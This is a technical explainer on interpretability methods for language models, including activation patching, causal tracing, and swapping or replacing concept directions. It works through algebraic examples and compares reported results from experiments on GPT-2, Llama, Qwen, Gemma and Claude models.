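On factual prompts, the first MLP block of GPT-2 small ranked first of 24 blocks by swapping but only ninth by zeroing. Its sensitivity to a swap was 2.31 times its sensitivity to zeroing. In one example, the prompt was "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", and a swap from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the correct answer, "Yahoo", from first place in the model's predictions to 95th. On the Mary and John task, zeroing the same block had more effect than swapping it.

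Suppose a block adds an amount c to Y, and c has mean m and variance V over the prompts. Zeroing the block changes Y by c, so the average squared change is V + m². Swapping in the value from a random prompt changes Y by the difference between two draws of c, so the average squared change is 2V. Swapping therefore changes Y more than zeroing does when the block's contribution varies a lot between prompts (V > m²), and less when the contribution is large but nearly constant.

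If contributions added up like this, a swap could have at most twice the effect of zeroing. The measured ratio is 2.31, which suggests that later layers also process the wrong content nonlinearly. This calculation is only a guide, because Guo and colleagues chose donor prompts with similar outputs instead of random ones. They also found more direct evidence. Holding the late attention and MLP outputs at their clean values during the same swap undid 82% of its effect.

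Guo and colleagues also found that swapping had a larger effect than mean ablation. This is weaker support than it seems, because mean ablation gives V in the additive case, so swapping would have the larger effect for any block. A pruning test is more convincing, because the swap ranking did better even though the test itself works by zeroing blocks. Keeping only the top two blocks from the swap ranking and zeroing the other 22 gave an accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 57.4% for the top two from the zero-ablation ranking.

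### Following one path

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the patched site. If patching head A changes the answer, A may act on the output directly or through a later head B. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for language models, can distinguish these cases. They ran the model on the original prompt but let only selected later components receive A's replacement output. To measure A's direct effect on the logits, for example, they kept all later attention heads at their original outputs.

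"Interpretability in the Wild" started at the logits and worked backwards. Three heads, called name movers, had a large positive direct effect on the answer, and two others had a large negative one. The search then moved to heads that influenced where the name movers attend, and continued until it had produced a 26-head circuit (a subset of components that performs most of the task).

Explanations like this combine many separate measurements, but patching one site at a time generally can't show whether a head would have the same effect on the logit difference after an earlier head had changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines this problem in the Mary and John circuit. Kadu and colleagues changed an earlier head and measured a name mover's effect again, by setting the name mover's output first to the clean value and then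 to a replacement. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. This is reassuring for this one connection, but they describe the result as exploratory, and their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

### Causal tracing

The best-known early use of patching in language models was a search for where the models store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") instead of using matched counterfactual prompts. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, and it lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored one clean activation at a time and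 measured how much the probability recovered. This method, which they called causal tracing, is a form of denoising.

Activations near the end of the prompt in the last layers had a strong effect, as expected. Surprisingly, activations at the last token of the subject in the middle layers did too. Restoring the residual stream there at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the drop caused by the noise.

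Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block did almost nothing, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for MLP blocks and 1.6 for attention blocks. They also restored an early activation while keeping the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. The activation lost its effect, so it must have worked through those MLP blocks. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

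The size of this middle-layer peak depends heavily on the method. Zhang and Nanda later repeated the MLP experiment in GPT-2 XL, using noise and matched prompts ("The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in") separately. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with matched prompts.

Noise may inflate the peak by putting the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence of this in the Mary and John task. On clean prompts, the name movers give 58% of their attention to the right name. When a matched prompt swaps the names' roles, they attend to the other name in the same way. With noise, they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide the name movers brought back the whole logit difference with matched prompts, but only about half of it with noise. Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss the noise results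 as illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks the matched prompts gave the sharper peak. The amount of noise also matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the answer without any patch.

Restoring several layers together can also have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately. With noise and windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times that sum. This effect comes from the whole window, so it can't be attributed to the layer at its centre.

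The choice of metric also affects the results. With matched prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that the summed effects at the last subject token were 4.3 times those at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.2 times when they measured the logit difference. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, because it can't fall below zero, while the logit difference has no lower limit. If the counterfactual run gives the right answer a probability of 3%, no patch can lower it by more than 3 percentage points, so a head that works against that answer appears to have little effect.

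*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used causal tracing on four models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, and found the same two sites. But it used the same noise level, windows of layers for the separate blocks, and probability as the metric, so its results don't settle how strong the middle-layer site is. There is good evidence that middle-layer MLPs at the subject take part in recalling facts, but much weaker evidence that recall is concentrated there. Whether a traced site is the best place to edit is a separate question.

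### How patching differs from adding a vector

| | Activation patching | Additive steering |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the new value | A run on another prompt (the donor run) | A vector computed in advance, often from many prompts |
| Size | Whatever the model computed in the donor run | Set by the researcher through α |
| Old activation | Overwritten | Kept, with the vector added on top |
| Use on a new prompt | Normally needs a new matched donor run | Can reuse the same vector |

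Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, used both activation patching and additive steering on small Llama and Qwen models. Each prompt with good news, such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", was paired with a neutral prompt about an email. Venkatesh copied clean activations into the neutral run one layer at a time to find the layer where they had the most effect, then computed a mean-difference direction at that layer from 50 of the pairs. Adding a multiple α of this direction to the activations for unrelated sentences, such as one about borrowing a library book, made the models' responses more positive. Steering needed no donor run, but it required choosing α, and Venkatesh tried values from −20 to 20.

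Patching avoids two of the problems with addition. It replaces the old "spider" representation instead of adding to it, and the new activation has a size the model itself produced. The new activation may still be an unusual match for the rest of the run, since the later layers receive information about a bee from one position and about a web from another.

The main drawback of activation patching is that it copies the whole activation, including whatever the donor run held at that site about its wording, topic and question. Suppose we want the model to count an ant's legs, and we copy an activation from a sentence about how many eggs an ant lays. We may bring in "ant" but also replace "legs" with "eggs".

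Guo and colleagues measured how much this matters by controlling what the donor prompt shared with the original. At the first MLP block, the sensitivity to a swap was 0.214 when the donor had a different subject and asked for a different kind of fact. It fell only to 0.172 when the subject was the same, but to 0.081 when the kind of fact was the same, so most of the effect at this block came from the question and its wording. The subject mattered more at the attention block in layer 9, where using the same subject cut the sensitivity from 0.067 to 0.014.

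Matching the donor closely reduces the unwanted content, but only for features the researcher thinks to match. Even our two leg-counting prompts differ in more than the number of legs, since one is about webs and the other about honey, and a copied activation may carry that difference along with the animal.

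## Removing one direction and then adding another

Copying a whole activation from another run replaces more than the information about the animal. To change only the animal, an editor can instead remove the activation's "spider" component and add an "ant" component. The editor then has to decide how much "ant" to add and what to do if the two directions overlap.

### Setting a reading to a known level

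Affine concept editing, which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose proposed in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, answers the first question for a single direction. It removes the activation's component along the direction, restores the component that an activation without the concept would normally have, and then adds a chosen amount. Let m⁺ be the average activation on prompts with the concept, m⁻ the average on prompts without it, and δ = m⁺ − m⁻ the difference. With proj(x) for the projection of x onto δ, the edit is

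h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(m⁻) + αδ

The first three terms are centred projection removal with m⁻ as the reference activation, and the last is additive steering.

Because δ keeps its original length, α has a fixed meaning. At α = 0 the new reading equals the average for prompts without the concept, and at α = 1 it equals the average for prompts with it. In the earlier example, the "spider" reading averages 5 without spiders and 9 with them, so δ has length 4. The edit sets the reading to 5 + 4α, whatever it was before. Adding δ without removing the component first would raise a typical spider-free prompt from 5 to 9 and a typical spider prompt from 9 to 13. Removing the component and adding δ without the baseline would give a reading of 4, which is lower than the average for prompts that don't mention spiders.

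In tests on ten open-weight models, the edit controlled refusal more consistently across prompts than addition alone did, though not perfectly. It also sets every activation to the same value along the direction, which discards any information in how that value differed between prompts. Marshall and colleagues accept that addition may be preferable when the aim is only to make a behaviour more likely.

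Applying this edit twice, with α = 0 for "spider" and α = 1 for "ant", could turn the spider into an ant. But if the two directions aren't orthogonal, the second edit changes the reading that the first one set, so it's better to set both readings at once.

### Swapping two coordinates

Gurnee and colleagues do this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, with the edit that changed the answer from "8" to "6". Let s be the source direction ("spider") and t the target direction ("ant"), both of length one. Any activation is a mixture of the two plus a remainder r at right angles to both:

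h = c_s s + c_t t + r

The numbers c_s and c_t are the activation's coordinates. When s and t overlap, a coordinate differs from a reading, because the reading along s also picks up the part of t that points the same way: s·h = c_s + (s·t)c_t. To recover the coordinates, put s and t side by side as the columns of a matrix V = [s t] and multiply h by the pseudoinverse of V, written V⁺. For two directions of length one, c = V⁺h works out as

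c_s = (s·h − (s·t)(t·h)) / (1 − (s·t)²)

and the same with s and t exchanged for c_t. The swap is then

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two coordinates. The difference σ(c) − c has the entries c_t − c_s and c_s − c_t, so

h′ = h + (c_t − c_s)s + (c_s − c_t)t = h + (c_s − c_t)(t − s)

This swap is additive steering along t − s, with the coefficient c_s − c_t computed from each activation. Adding t − s with a fixed coefficient α gives the same result only on activations where α = c_s − c_t. At a token position with neither animal in it, both coordinates are zero and the swap does nothing, while a fixed addition would still add "ant" and push "spider" below zero. Where the activation already has more "ant" than "spider", the coefficient is negative, so the swap increases "spider" and reduces "ant". An exchange should do this, but it is a problem if the goal is to increase "ant" everywhere.

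The formula also works for more than two directions. In an experiment on counting the characters in a line of text, Gurnee and colleagues mapped each count in the forties to the matching count in the sixties with a single edit.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have three entries, with

s = (1, 0, 0)
t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
h = 5s + t + (0, 0, 2) = (5.6, 0.8, 2)

The overlap s·t is 0.6, which is larger than we would expect for most pairs of concepts but makes the effects easy to see. The third entry stands for everything else in the activation, such as the fact that the question is about legs. The table shows the result of each of four edits.

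| Edit | New activation | Reading along s | Reading along t | Length | Coordinates (c_s, c_t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5.6, 0.8, 2) | 5.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5, 1 |
| Add 5t | (8.6, 4.8, 2) | 8.6 | 9.0 | 10.05 | 5, 6 |
| Remove s, then add 5t | (3, 4.8, 2) | 3.0 | 5.64 | 6.00 | −0.6, 6 |
| Swap | (4, 4, 2) | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 1, 5 |
| Add 5t, then remove s | (0, 4.8, 2) | 0 | 3.84 | 5.2 | −3.6, 6 |

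Adding "ant" without first removing "spider" raises the "spider" reading from 5.6 to 8.6, because the "ant" vector points partly along "spider". The "ant" reading then leads by only 0.4. The activation's length also grows from 6.0 to 10.05, so the next block's normalisation shrinks the third entry by 40%. If "spider" is removed before "ant" is added, "ant" leads by 1.6 and the third entry does not shrink.

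The length of 6.00 after removing s and adding 5t is a coincidence of the numbers, but the swap always preserves length when s and t are equally long, because it reflects the activation in a mirror halfway between the two directions. Within the plane of s and t, the original activation lies 8° from s, and the swapped one lies 8° from t.

Rotation is another way to keep the length. Vu and Nguyen, in *Angular Steering*, take the activation's projection p onto a chosen plane and replace it with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle θ:

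h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ are orthogonal unit vectors that span the plane. In the example, p has length 5.66, so rotating it all the way to t would give coordinates of 0 and 5.66. The rotation sends every activation to the same angle, so it loses the proportions of the original mixture, while the swap keeps them but reverses their order.

### Details that change the swap

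The swap no longer preserves length if the two vectors have different lengths. If the "ant" vector were twice as long as the "spider" vector, the same coordinate would stand for twice as much "ant", so the swap would turn five units of "spider" into ten units of "ant". This can happen in practice. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, by Huang and Wang, uses J-lens vectors, the directions that Gurnee and colleagues compute for single vocabulary words, and keeps them at their original lengths.

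Gurnee and colleagues also used a double-strength version, which subtracts twice as much of the source and adds twice as much of the target. In the example, this gives coordinates of −3 and 9 and a length of 7.85. This is no longer an exchange, because the "spider" coordinate is now negative.

Their description of one experiment differs slightly from the formula. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and the model settled on soccer. To make it answer "rugby", they subtracted the projection onto the "soccer" vector and added an equally large amount of "rugby". In the notation above, that edit is

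h′ = h + (s·h)(t − s)

which steers along t − s as the swap does, but with a coefficient of s·h instead of c_s − c_t. In the worked example the coefficients are 5.6 and 4. The two edits coincide when the activation has no "rugby" in it to begin with. Gurnee and colleagues chose replacement sports from outside the model's ten likeliest answers, so the difference was probably small.

Applying the swap at several layers in a row causes a more serious problem. The swap is its own inverse, and what the first edit wrote may still be in the stream at the next layer, so the second edit may undo the first. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives some evidence of how long an edit lasts, from an experiment that added a vector at one layer of a Qwen or Llama model and subtracted it at a later one. In all fourteen cases, the subtraction eliminated the vector's effect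 on the task unless the subtraction came late in the network, which suggests that the later layers still depended on the added vector itself.

A second swap, computed from the edited activation, would therefore restore most of the spider component. Gurnee and colleagues clamp their swaps, which avoids this as long as the fixed values come from the unedited run. Huang and Wang instead define the swap on the already edited activation and apply it at every layer of the language model in order. If implemented as written, every second layer would undo the previous layer's swap, which might partly explain why the swap redirected fewer answers than their other edits.

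### Why order matters

Two of the edits in the table use the same removal and the same addition, but removing first leaves a "spider" reading of 3.0 and removing last leaves a reading of zero. For an added amount β, the formulas are

remove, then add: h′ = h − (s·h)s + βt
add, then remove: h′ = h − (s·h)s + β(t − (s·t)s)

The results of the two orders differ by β(s·t)s, which is 5 × 0.6 = 3 units of s in the example. If the editor removes "spider" first, adding the "ant" vector puts some of that direction back. If the editor removes it last, the removal also takes away the part of "ant" along "spider", and the "ant" reading falls to 3.84, below its value before the edit. When the directions are at right angles, s·t is zero and the order makes no difference.

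An ordinary activation about ants would have a nonzero "spider" reading because the two directions overlap. For example, 5t has a "spider" reading of 3 even though its "spider" coordinate is zero. Later layers that can tell ants from spiders have presumably learned to work with such readings. Forcing the reading to zero requires a "spider" coordinate of −3.6, which the model may never have produced in training. Removing "spider" before adding "ant" therefore seems the better default for making the model compute with "ant". Removing "spider" last makes sense for testing whether the model needs anything along s, since it guarantees that nothing is left there at that layer.

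Even removing first overshoots a little. The original "spider" reading of 5.6 includes 0.6 that comes from the "ant" already present, and projection removal takes that away too, leaving a coordinate of −0.6. An editor can avoid both problems by choosing the coordinates directly:

h′ = h + V(c* − c)

With c* = (0, 5), the result is (3, 4, 2), which has five units of "ant" and no "spider". The swap is the special case where c* is the old coordinates in reverse order. As with projection removal, zero may be the wrong baseline. If so, the editor should measure the coordinates from an average activation instead of the origin.

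### Removing a task and adding a concept

Spider and ant are alternatives because the later layers can use either one as the animal the question is about. Tasks can be exchanged in the same way. In the experiment on choices between A and B, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for the strategy that one prompt called for, such as "repeat", and added the directions for "switch" from the other prompt, so the later layers still had a strategy to use.

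An editor might instead remove a task direction and add a concept direction. Suppose the examples in a prompt have set the model to give antonyms, and the editor removes the "antonym" direction and adds one for the concept "French". The edited activation now specifies a language but no task, so we can't tell from the algebra what the model will do. It might translate the word, or it might recover the antonym task from the examples, which are still in the prompt and available to attention.

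A disappointing result could therefore come from the missing task as easily as from a weak "French" vector. A fairer test would replace "give the antonym" with "translate into French". Opiełka and colleagues built prompts with two competing tasks like these. Each contained three examples of one relation, then two of translation from English to French, and then a new word. Without steering, the models tended to translate the word. The researchers steered towards the first relation by adding its vector, but they did not remove the translation task.

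Adding the concept direction can also restore part of the task if the two directions overlap. Let d be the task direction and v the concept direction. After the editor removes d and adds βv, the task reading is β(d·v). If the "antonym" reading was originally 4, the overlap d·v is 0.3 and β is 10, the new reading is 3, or three quarters of the original. Such an overlap is quite likely if the researcher estimated the "French" direction from prompts in which the model was also performing a task.

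The remedy is to orthogonalise the concept vector, which means subtracting its own component along the task direction before adding it:

v⊥ = v − (d·v)d

Adding v⊥ leaves the task reading at zero. Adding v first and then removing d gives the same result. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) takes one direction for abstaining from an answer and one for refusing a request, and uses this formula to remove each from the other. It then scales each remainder back to length one and steers with the same strength as before.

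Orthogonalising v against d can weaken the concept being added. Adding βv raises the reading along v by β, but adding βv⊥ raises it by only β(1 − (d·v)²), a loss of 9% at an overlap of 0.3 and 36% at 0.6. Scaling v⊥ back to length one reduces these losses to 5% and 20%, but it can't restore the component of v along d, which later layers may partly use to detect the concept. At very high overlaps, the scaling also magnifies any error in the estimated directions, since it multiplies what remains by 3.2 at an overlap of 0.95.

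This risk is greatest when the overlap reflects something both behaviours need. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tried orthogonalising two directions, one for yielding to a user without good reason and one for revising an answer rationally. Both behaviours involve changing an answer, so if the shared part represents that change, removing it could weaken both. The paper presents the experiment as preliminary.

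### How much to take from another run

In the edits so far, the editor chooses the new values or calculates them from the activation itself. The values can instead come from a donor run on a matched prompt that contains the target concept. Huang and Wang compared several possibilities in models that process images and text. In one example, the model sees a Canadian flag and has to name the country's capital, while the donor run uses an Australian flag and the same question.

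For the worked example, suppose the donor activation is 5t + (0, 0, −1) = (3, 4, −1). It has no "spider", five units of "ant", and a different third entry. The table orders the edits by how much of the donor activation they use.

| Edit | Taken from the donor run | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5t | Nothing | (8.6, 4.8, 2) |
| Remove s, then inject t | Nothing | (1.68, 3.04, 2) |
| Set the reading along t − s | One number | (3.8, 4.4, 2) |
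| Replace the component in the plane of s and t | Two numbers | (3, 4, 2) |
| Replace the whole activation | All three numbers | (3, 4, −1) |

Huang and Wang call the second edit AbIn, for ablation and injection. It removes everything in the space spanned by a set of source directions and adds the average of a set of target directions. The size of the addition is α times the length of the source component before any edit, and they set α to 0.5 in their main comparison. With one direction for each concept, the rule removes 5.6 units of s and adds 2.8 of t. The "ant" reading is then 3.44, lower than the original 4.0.

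The rule adds even less with larger sets, because Huang and Wang don't rescale the averaged direction to length one. The average of 25 perpendicular unit vectors has length 0.2, so with α = 0.5 the edit would add a tenth of the length it removed. Real directions for one concept overlap, so the shortfall would be smaller, but it could still help explain why this edit worked less well as the sets grew.

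Setting a single reading to its value in the donor run avoids the need for such a rule. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used this edit to study whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on the hint that swayed the answer. The prompt contains a multiple-choice question and a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. In the donor prompt, the expert endorses a different wrong option. The direction v, of length one, is the estimated difference between the effects of the two options on the activation. Eftekharizadeh made two edits along it. One erases the component along v, which is projection removal. The other, called interchange, sets the reading to its value in the donor run:

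h′ = h + (v·h_donor − v·h)v

Neither operation has a strength to tune. In the worked example, the corresponding direction is t − s scaled to length one. The interchange gives coordinates of 0.5 and 5.5, which removes nearly all the "spider". Some remains because a single number can match the donor's difference between the two animals but not their total. Setting the reading along t alone would do much worse, raising the "ant" reading to the donor's 5.0 but leaving a "spider" reading of 6.2.

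These edits have no strength to choose, but they still differ in size. Erasing a direction moves the activation by |v·h|, and an interchange moves it by |v·h_donor − v·h|. In the example, erasing s moves the activation by 5.6 and erasing t moves it by 4.0, even though both directions have length one. If erasing s changed the answer more, that could be because the edit was larger, so Eftekharizadeh reports the size of every edit alongside its effect.

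Subspace patching extends the interchange to several directions at once. If P projects onto the space they span, the edit is

h′ = (I − P)h + P h_donor

where I is the identity matrix, so (I − P)h is the part of the original activation outside the space. In the worked example, the editor no longer has to choose how much "ant" to add or which step to do first. Huang and Wang, who call this edit SubRep, combined the directions for both countries. They used either different forms of each country's name or a larger set fitted to the activation, which for Canada included "maple". *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) also edits a whole subspace, one that contains the mean-difference direction and related structure around it, and can interpolate as well as replace.

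A larger subspace captures more of the concept, but it also copies more from the donor run that the editor may not want, possibly including the donor's answer. For the capital question, Huang and Wang excluded words for the capitals when they chose the fitted set, so that the edit would act on the country. A subspace patch can also mislead by changing the answer through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. If the subspace fills the whole activation space, the edit becomes ordinary activation patching, which in the example overwrites the third entry and loses the question about legs.

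### Learning the size of an edit

Most steering methods still require a choice of α because matched donor runs usually aren't available for new prompts. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, calls tuning α an open research question and avoids it by using projection removal for its main comparison. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tries eight values between 0.5 and 5, refines the search around the best one, and reports the highest accuracy across all values and layers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* measures the strength in standard deviations of the activation, which makes values easier to compare between layers but still requires choosing a multiplier.

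Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, use donor runs during training to learn a direction w at the sizes the model itself produces. Their method, Concept DAS, builds on distributed alignment search, an earlier technique for finding where a model represents a variable. The edit is an interchange along the learned direction:

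h′ = h + (a − w·h)w

Each training example pairs an ordinary prompt x with a prompt x_c that contains the concept, and each prompt has its own response. Training then works as follows:

1. Run the model on x_c and record the reading a = w·h.
2. Run it on x with the reading along w set to a, and feed it the response to x_c one token at a time.
3. At each token, compare the edited model's probabilities for the next token with those of the unedited model on x_c.
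4. Do the same in reverse, setting the reading in the run on x_c to its value from x.
5. Adjust w to reduce the average difference in both directions.

Training measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The edit changes the activation by a − w·h, so during training its size is always the gap between two readings from the unedited model. If w is a poor direction, moving the reading across that gap won't reproduce the model's behaviour on the other prompt, and training has to improve w because it can't make the edit larger. By contrast, an objective that only rewards text about the concept can favour a vector so strong that the text becomes repetitive or unnatural. Because training runs in both directions, the same w can also introduce the concept or suppress it.

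Using natural sizes during training may well produce a better direction, but the user still has to tune the size of the edit on a new prompt, which has no donor run to supply a. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, Bao and colleagues report scores four to five times higher with a tuned factor than with a factor of one.

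## Experiments comparing addition, removal and replacement

The algebra gives reasons to remove an old direction before adding a new one, but it doesn't show how much difference this makes in a real model. Most of the relevant experiments use J-lens directions, the kind used in the spider swap.

### J-lens directions

J-lens is short for Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, and this one records how much each entry of the final layer's activation changes when each entry of an earlier activation changes slightly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compute the slopes from an activation at position t to the final layer at the same position and every later one. They then average over positions and over a thousand prompts that resemble training text:

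J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, position t), for t′ ≥ t

Let u be the fixed vector that gives a word's logit. Ignoring the final normalisation, a small change e in the earlier activation changes that logit by about u·(Je) on average. This equals (Jᵀu)·e, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged, so the word's direction at layer ℓ is

d = Jᵀu

Of all small changes of the same length, the one along d raises the word's average logit the most.

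For example, suppose activations have two entries and the logit of "ant" is the first entry of the final activation, so u = (1, 0). Suppose also that the later layers keep both entries and, on average, add half of the second to the first. Then d = (1, 0.5). An older method, the logit lens, uses u at every layer and would leave out the second entry's effect on the logit.

Averaging over prompts matters because the slopes for a single prompt also reflect how the model uses the activation in that particular prompt. Including later positions matters because a model may infer "spider" several words before it needs it.

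Unlike a mean difference, a J-lens direction requires no prompts about the concept. But it exists only for words that are single tokens, and in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers the method gives mostly noise. Steering with it might also change the model's words without changing what it computes, because the direction for "ant" is by definition the one that makes the model more likely to say "ant". The more informative experiments therefore edit a concept that the answer depends on but doesn't name.

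### Four edits on the same prompts

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, testing replacement, addition alone, removal alone and a random addition on five open-weight models.

They first needed directions for phrases such as "black hole", which J-lens can't supply. They put each phrase into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember it and then states that the capital of France is Paris. They subtracted the average activations for other concepts from the activations on the sentence about Paris. They then combined the results across token positions, choosing weights so that the directions this method gave for 300 single-token words agreed with those words' J-lens directions. To move a direction to another layer, they looked for the vector there that had the same average effect on the final layer.

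To check the method, Gong and colleagues split 500 other words into two tokens each, such as "air" and "port". In at least 98% of cases, the resulting direction was closer to the whole word's J-lens direction than to any of the other 499. The closest of 500 directions may still not be very close, though. A related check on three of the models used R-lens, a variant that computes the slopes differently. The median cosine with the word's own vector was only 0.34 to 0.45.

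The main test used 1,200 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same relation, but each depends on a different unnamed concept. One prompt of this kind asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model has to infer "black hole" to answer "event horizon". They edited each prompt towards its partner, which gave 2,400 trials per model. With s for the old concept's direction and t for the new one's, both of length one, the full edit is

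h′ = h − (s·h)s + βt

at each of several layers. The removal covers the last 12 positions of the prompt. The addition covers only as many positions at the end as the new concept has tokens, so for "black hole" it might cover two. The strength β is the size of the reading along t at the end of the unedited partner prompt, so nobody tuned it to make the edit succeed. The other three edits drop the addition, drop the removal, or drop the removal and put a random direction in place of t.

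A trial counts as a clean swap if the partner's answer is among the model's ten most likely next tokens and the original answer isn't. The table lists the clean-swap rates for the J-lens version.

| Model | Replacement | Addition alone | Removal alone | Random addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2% | 22.2% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44.2% | 31.8% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.9% | 24.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
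| Qwen3.6 27B | 15.7% | 6.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.0% | 54.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Replacement did best in every model. Its rate was always higher than the sum of the rates for addition and removal, which is an interaction in the sense of causal mediation analysis. Its advantage over addition alone ranged from 4 percentage points in the largest Llama model to 17 in Qwen3 14B.

A clean swap has two parts, and removal contributed much more to one than to the other:

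| Model | New answer in top ten: addition alone | New answer in top ten: replacement | Old answer in top ten: addition alone | Old answer in top ten: replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.6% | 45.5% | 38.7% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.9% | 48.0% | 26.2% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.8% | 48.6% | 38.6% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 20.1% | 27.6% | 48.7% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0% | 60.2% | 8.3% | 3.8% |

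Removing the old concept mainly makes the old answer less frequent. It makes the new answer more frequent by only 2 to 8 points. Removal therefore helps a lot in four of the five models when the old answer must disappear, but addition alone achieves most of the effect when the new answer only has to become likely.

In Llama 3.3 70B, the old answer stayed in the top ten in 8.3% of trials after addition alone and in 41.7% after removal alone. Adding the new concept displaced the old answer more often than removing the old concept did, and it left little for removal to improve. The later layers of this model may produce the answer for whichever concept has the higher reading, which would make removal unnecessary when the addition is strong enough, but the experiment doesn't test this.

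### Why removal alone does so little

Removing the old concept brought the new answer into the top ten in only 4–5% of trials, about as often as adding a random direction did. This is expected, since the edit adds nothing related to the new concept. More surprisingly, the old answer stayed in the top ten in 30–43% of trials.

The old concept may remain in other directions, or at positions before the last twelve. The model may also have reached its answer without representing the concept. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a concept implied by the prompt may not appear in the model's computation.

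A much broader removal does more damage. Gurnee and colleagues projected out the ten most active J-lens directions at every position in Sonnet 4.5 over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Over the widest range, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. The intermediate steps evidently depend on these directions, but removing them can't install a chosen alternative either.

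### How fair is the comparison?

The replacement and addition-only edits use the same β, which is a good feature of the design, but each edit is tested at only one strength. The addition-only edit might displace more old answers at a higher β, but we don't know whether it could displace as many as replacement does without damaging the model.

Adding β at each chosen layer could also push the reading along t well above its value in the partner prompt, because each addition stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it. Removal doesn't build up this way, because once the reading along s is zero there is nothing left to subtract.

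When the two directions overlap and the edit is repeated at several layers, the later rounds behave partly like adding t first and then removing s. At the first layer, adding t after removing s puts a little of s back. The removal at the next layer takes that part out again, along with anything the blocks in between have written along s.

The random edit is a control for addition only. The old answer stayed in the top ten in 90–97% of trials with the random edit, so a disturbance of this size doesn't usually push the answer out of the top ten. We can't conclude the same about removal. A fair control for removal would have to move the activation as far as the real removal does, but projecting out a random direction would hardly move it.

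The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of edit. Gong and colleagues also ran the full replacement with directions from Template Lens, which averages activations over 200 prompts leading up to each phrase. It then multiplies the difference in averages by the inverse of the covariance matrix, much as a linear classifier does. The clean-swap rate with these directions was between 1.4% and 9.8%, and in every model it was lower than the rate for addition alone with J-lens directions. The Template Lens directions were fairly good at detecting concepts, ranking the right one in the top ten for 68–81% of prompts when it was among the candidates. Their low swap rates fit the earlier finding that the best direction for detecting a concept can be a poor one to remove, although other differences between the two methods may also contribute.

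### Swapping unspoken concepts in Claude

The swap that turned "8" into "6" exchanges two coordinates, so it removes and adds in one step. Gurnee and colleagues also used it on several other kinds of prompt. In one, Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night," with a line ending in "the coming fight". Swapping the coordinates for "fight" and "light" at every position changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, which is hard to explain if the direction for "light" only makes the model say "light".

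In another example, the prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Swapping the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese for "big" to the Chinese for "long".

A larger test used 50 factual prompts, each with one unspoken intermediate step. Each trial swapped that step for a random one from the same category, and counted as a success only if the model's first choice became the answer that matched the replacement. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 70% runs from about 56% to 81%, so the difference between models may be due to chance. These figures also aren't comparable with the clean-swap rates above, because the models, prompts, directions and success criteria all differ.

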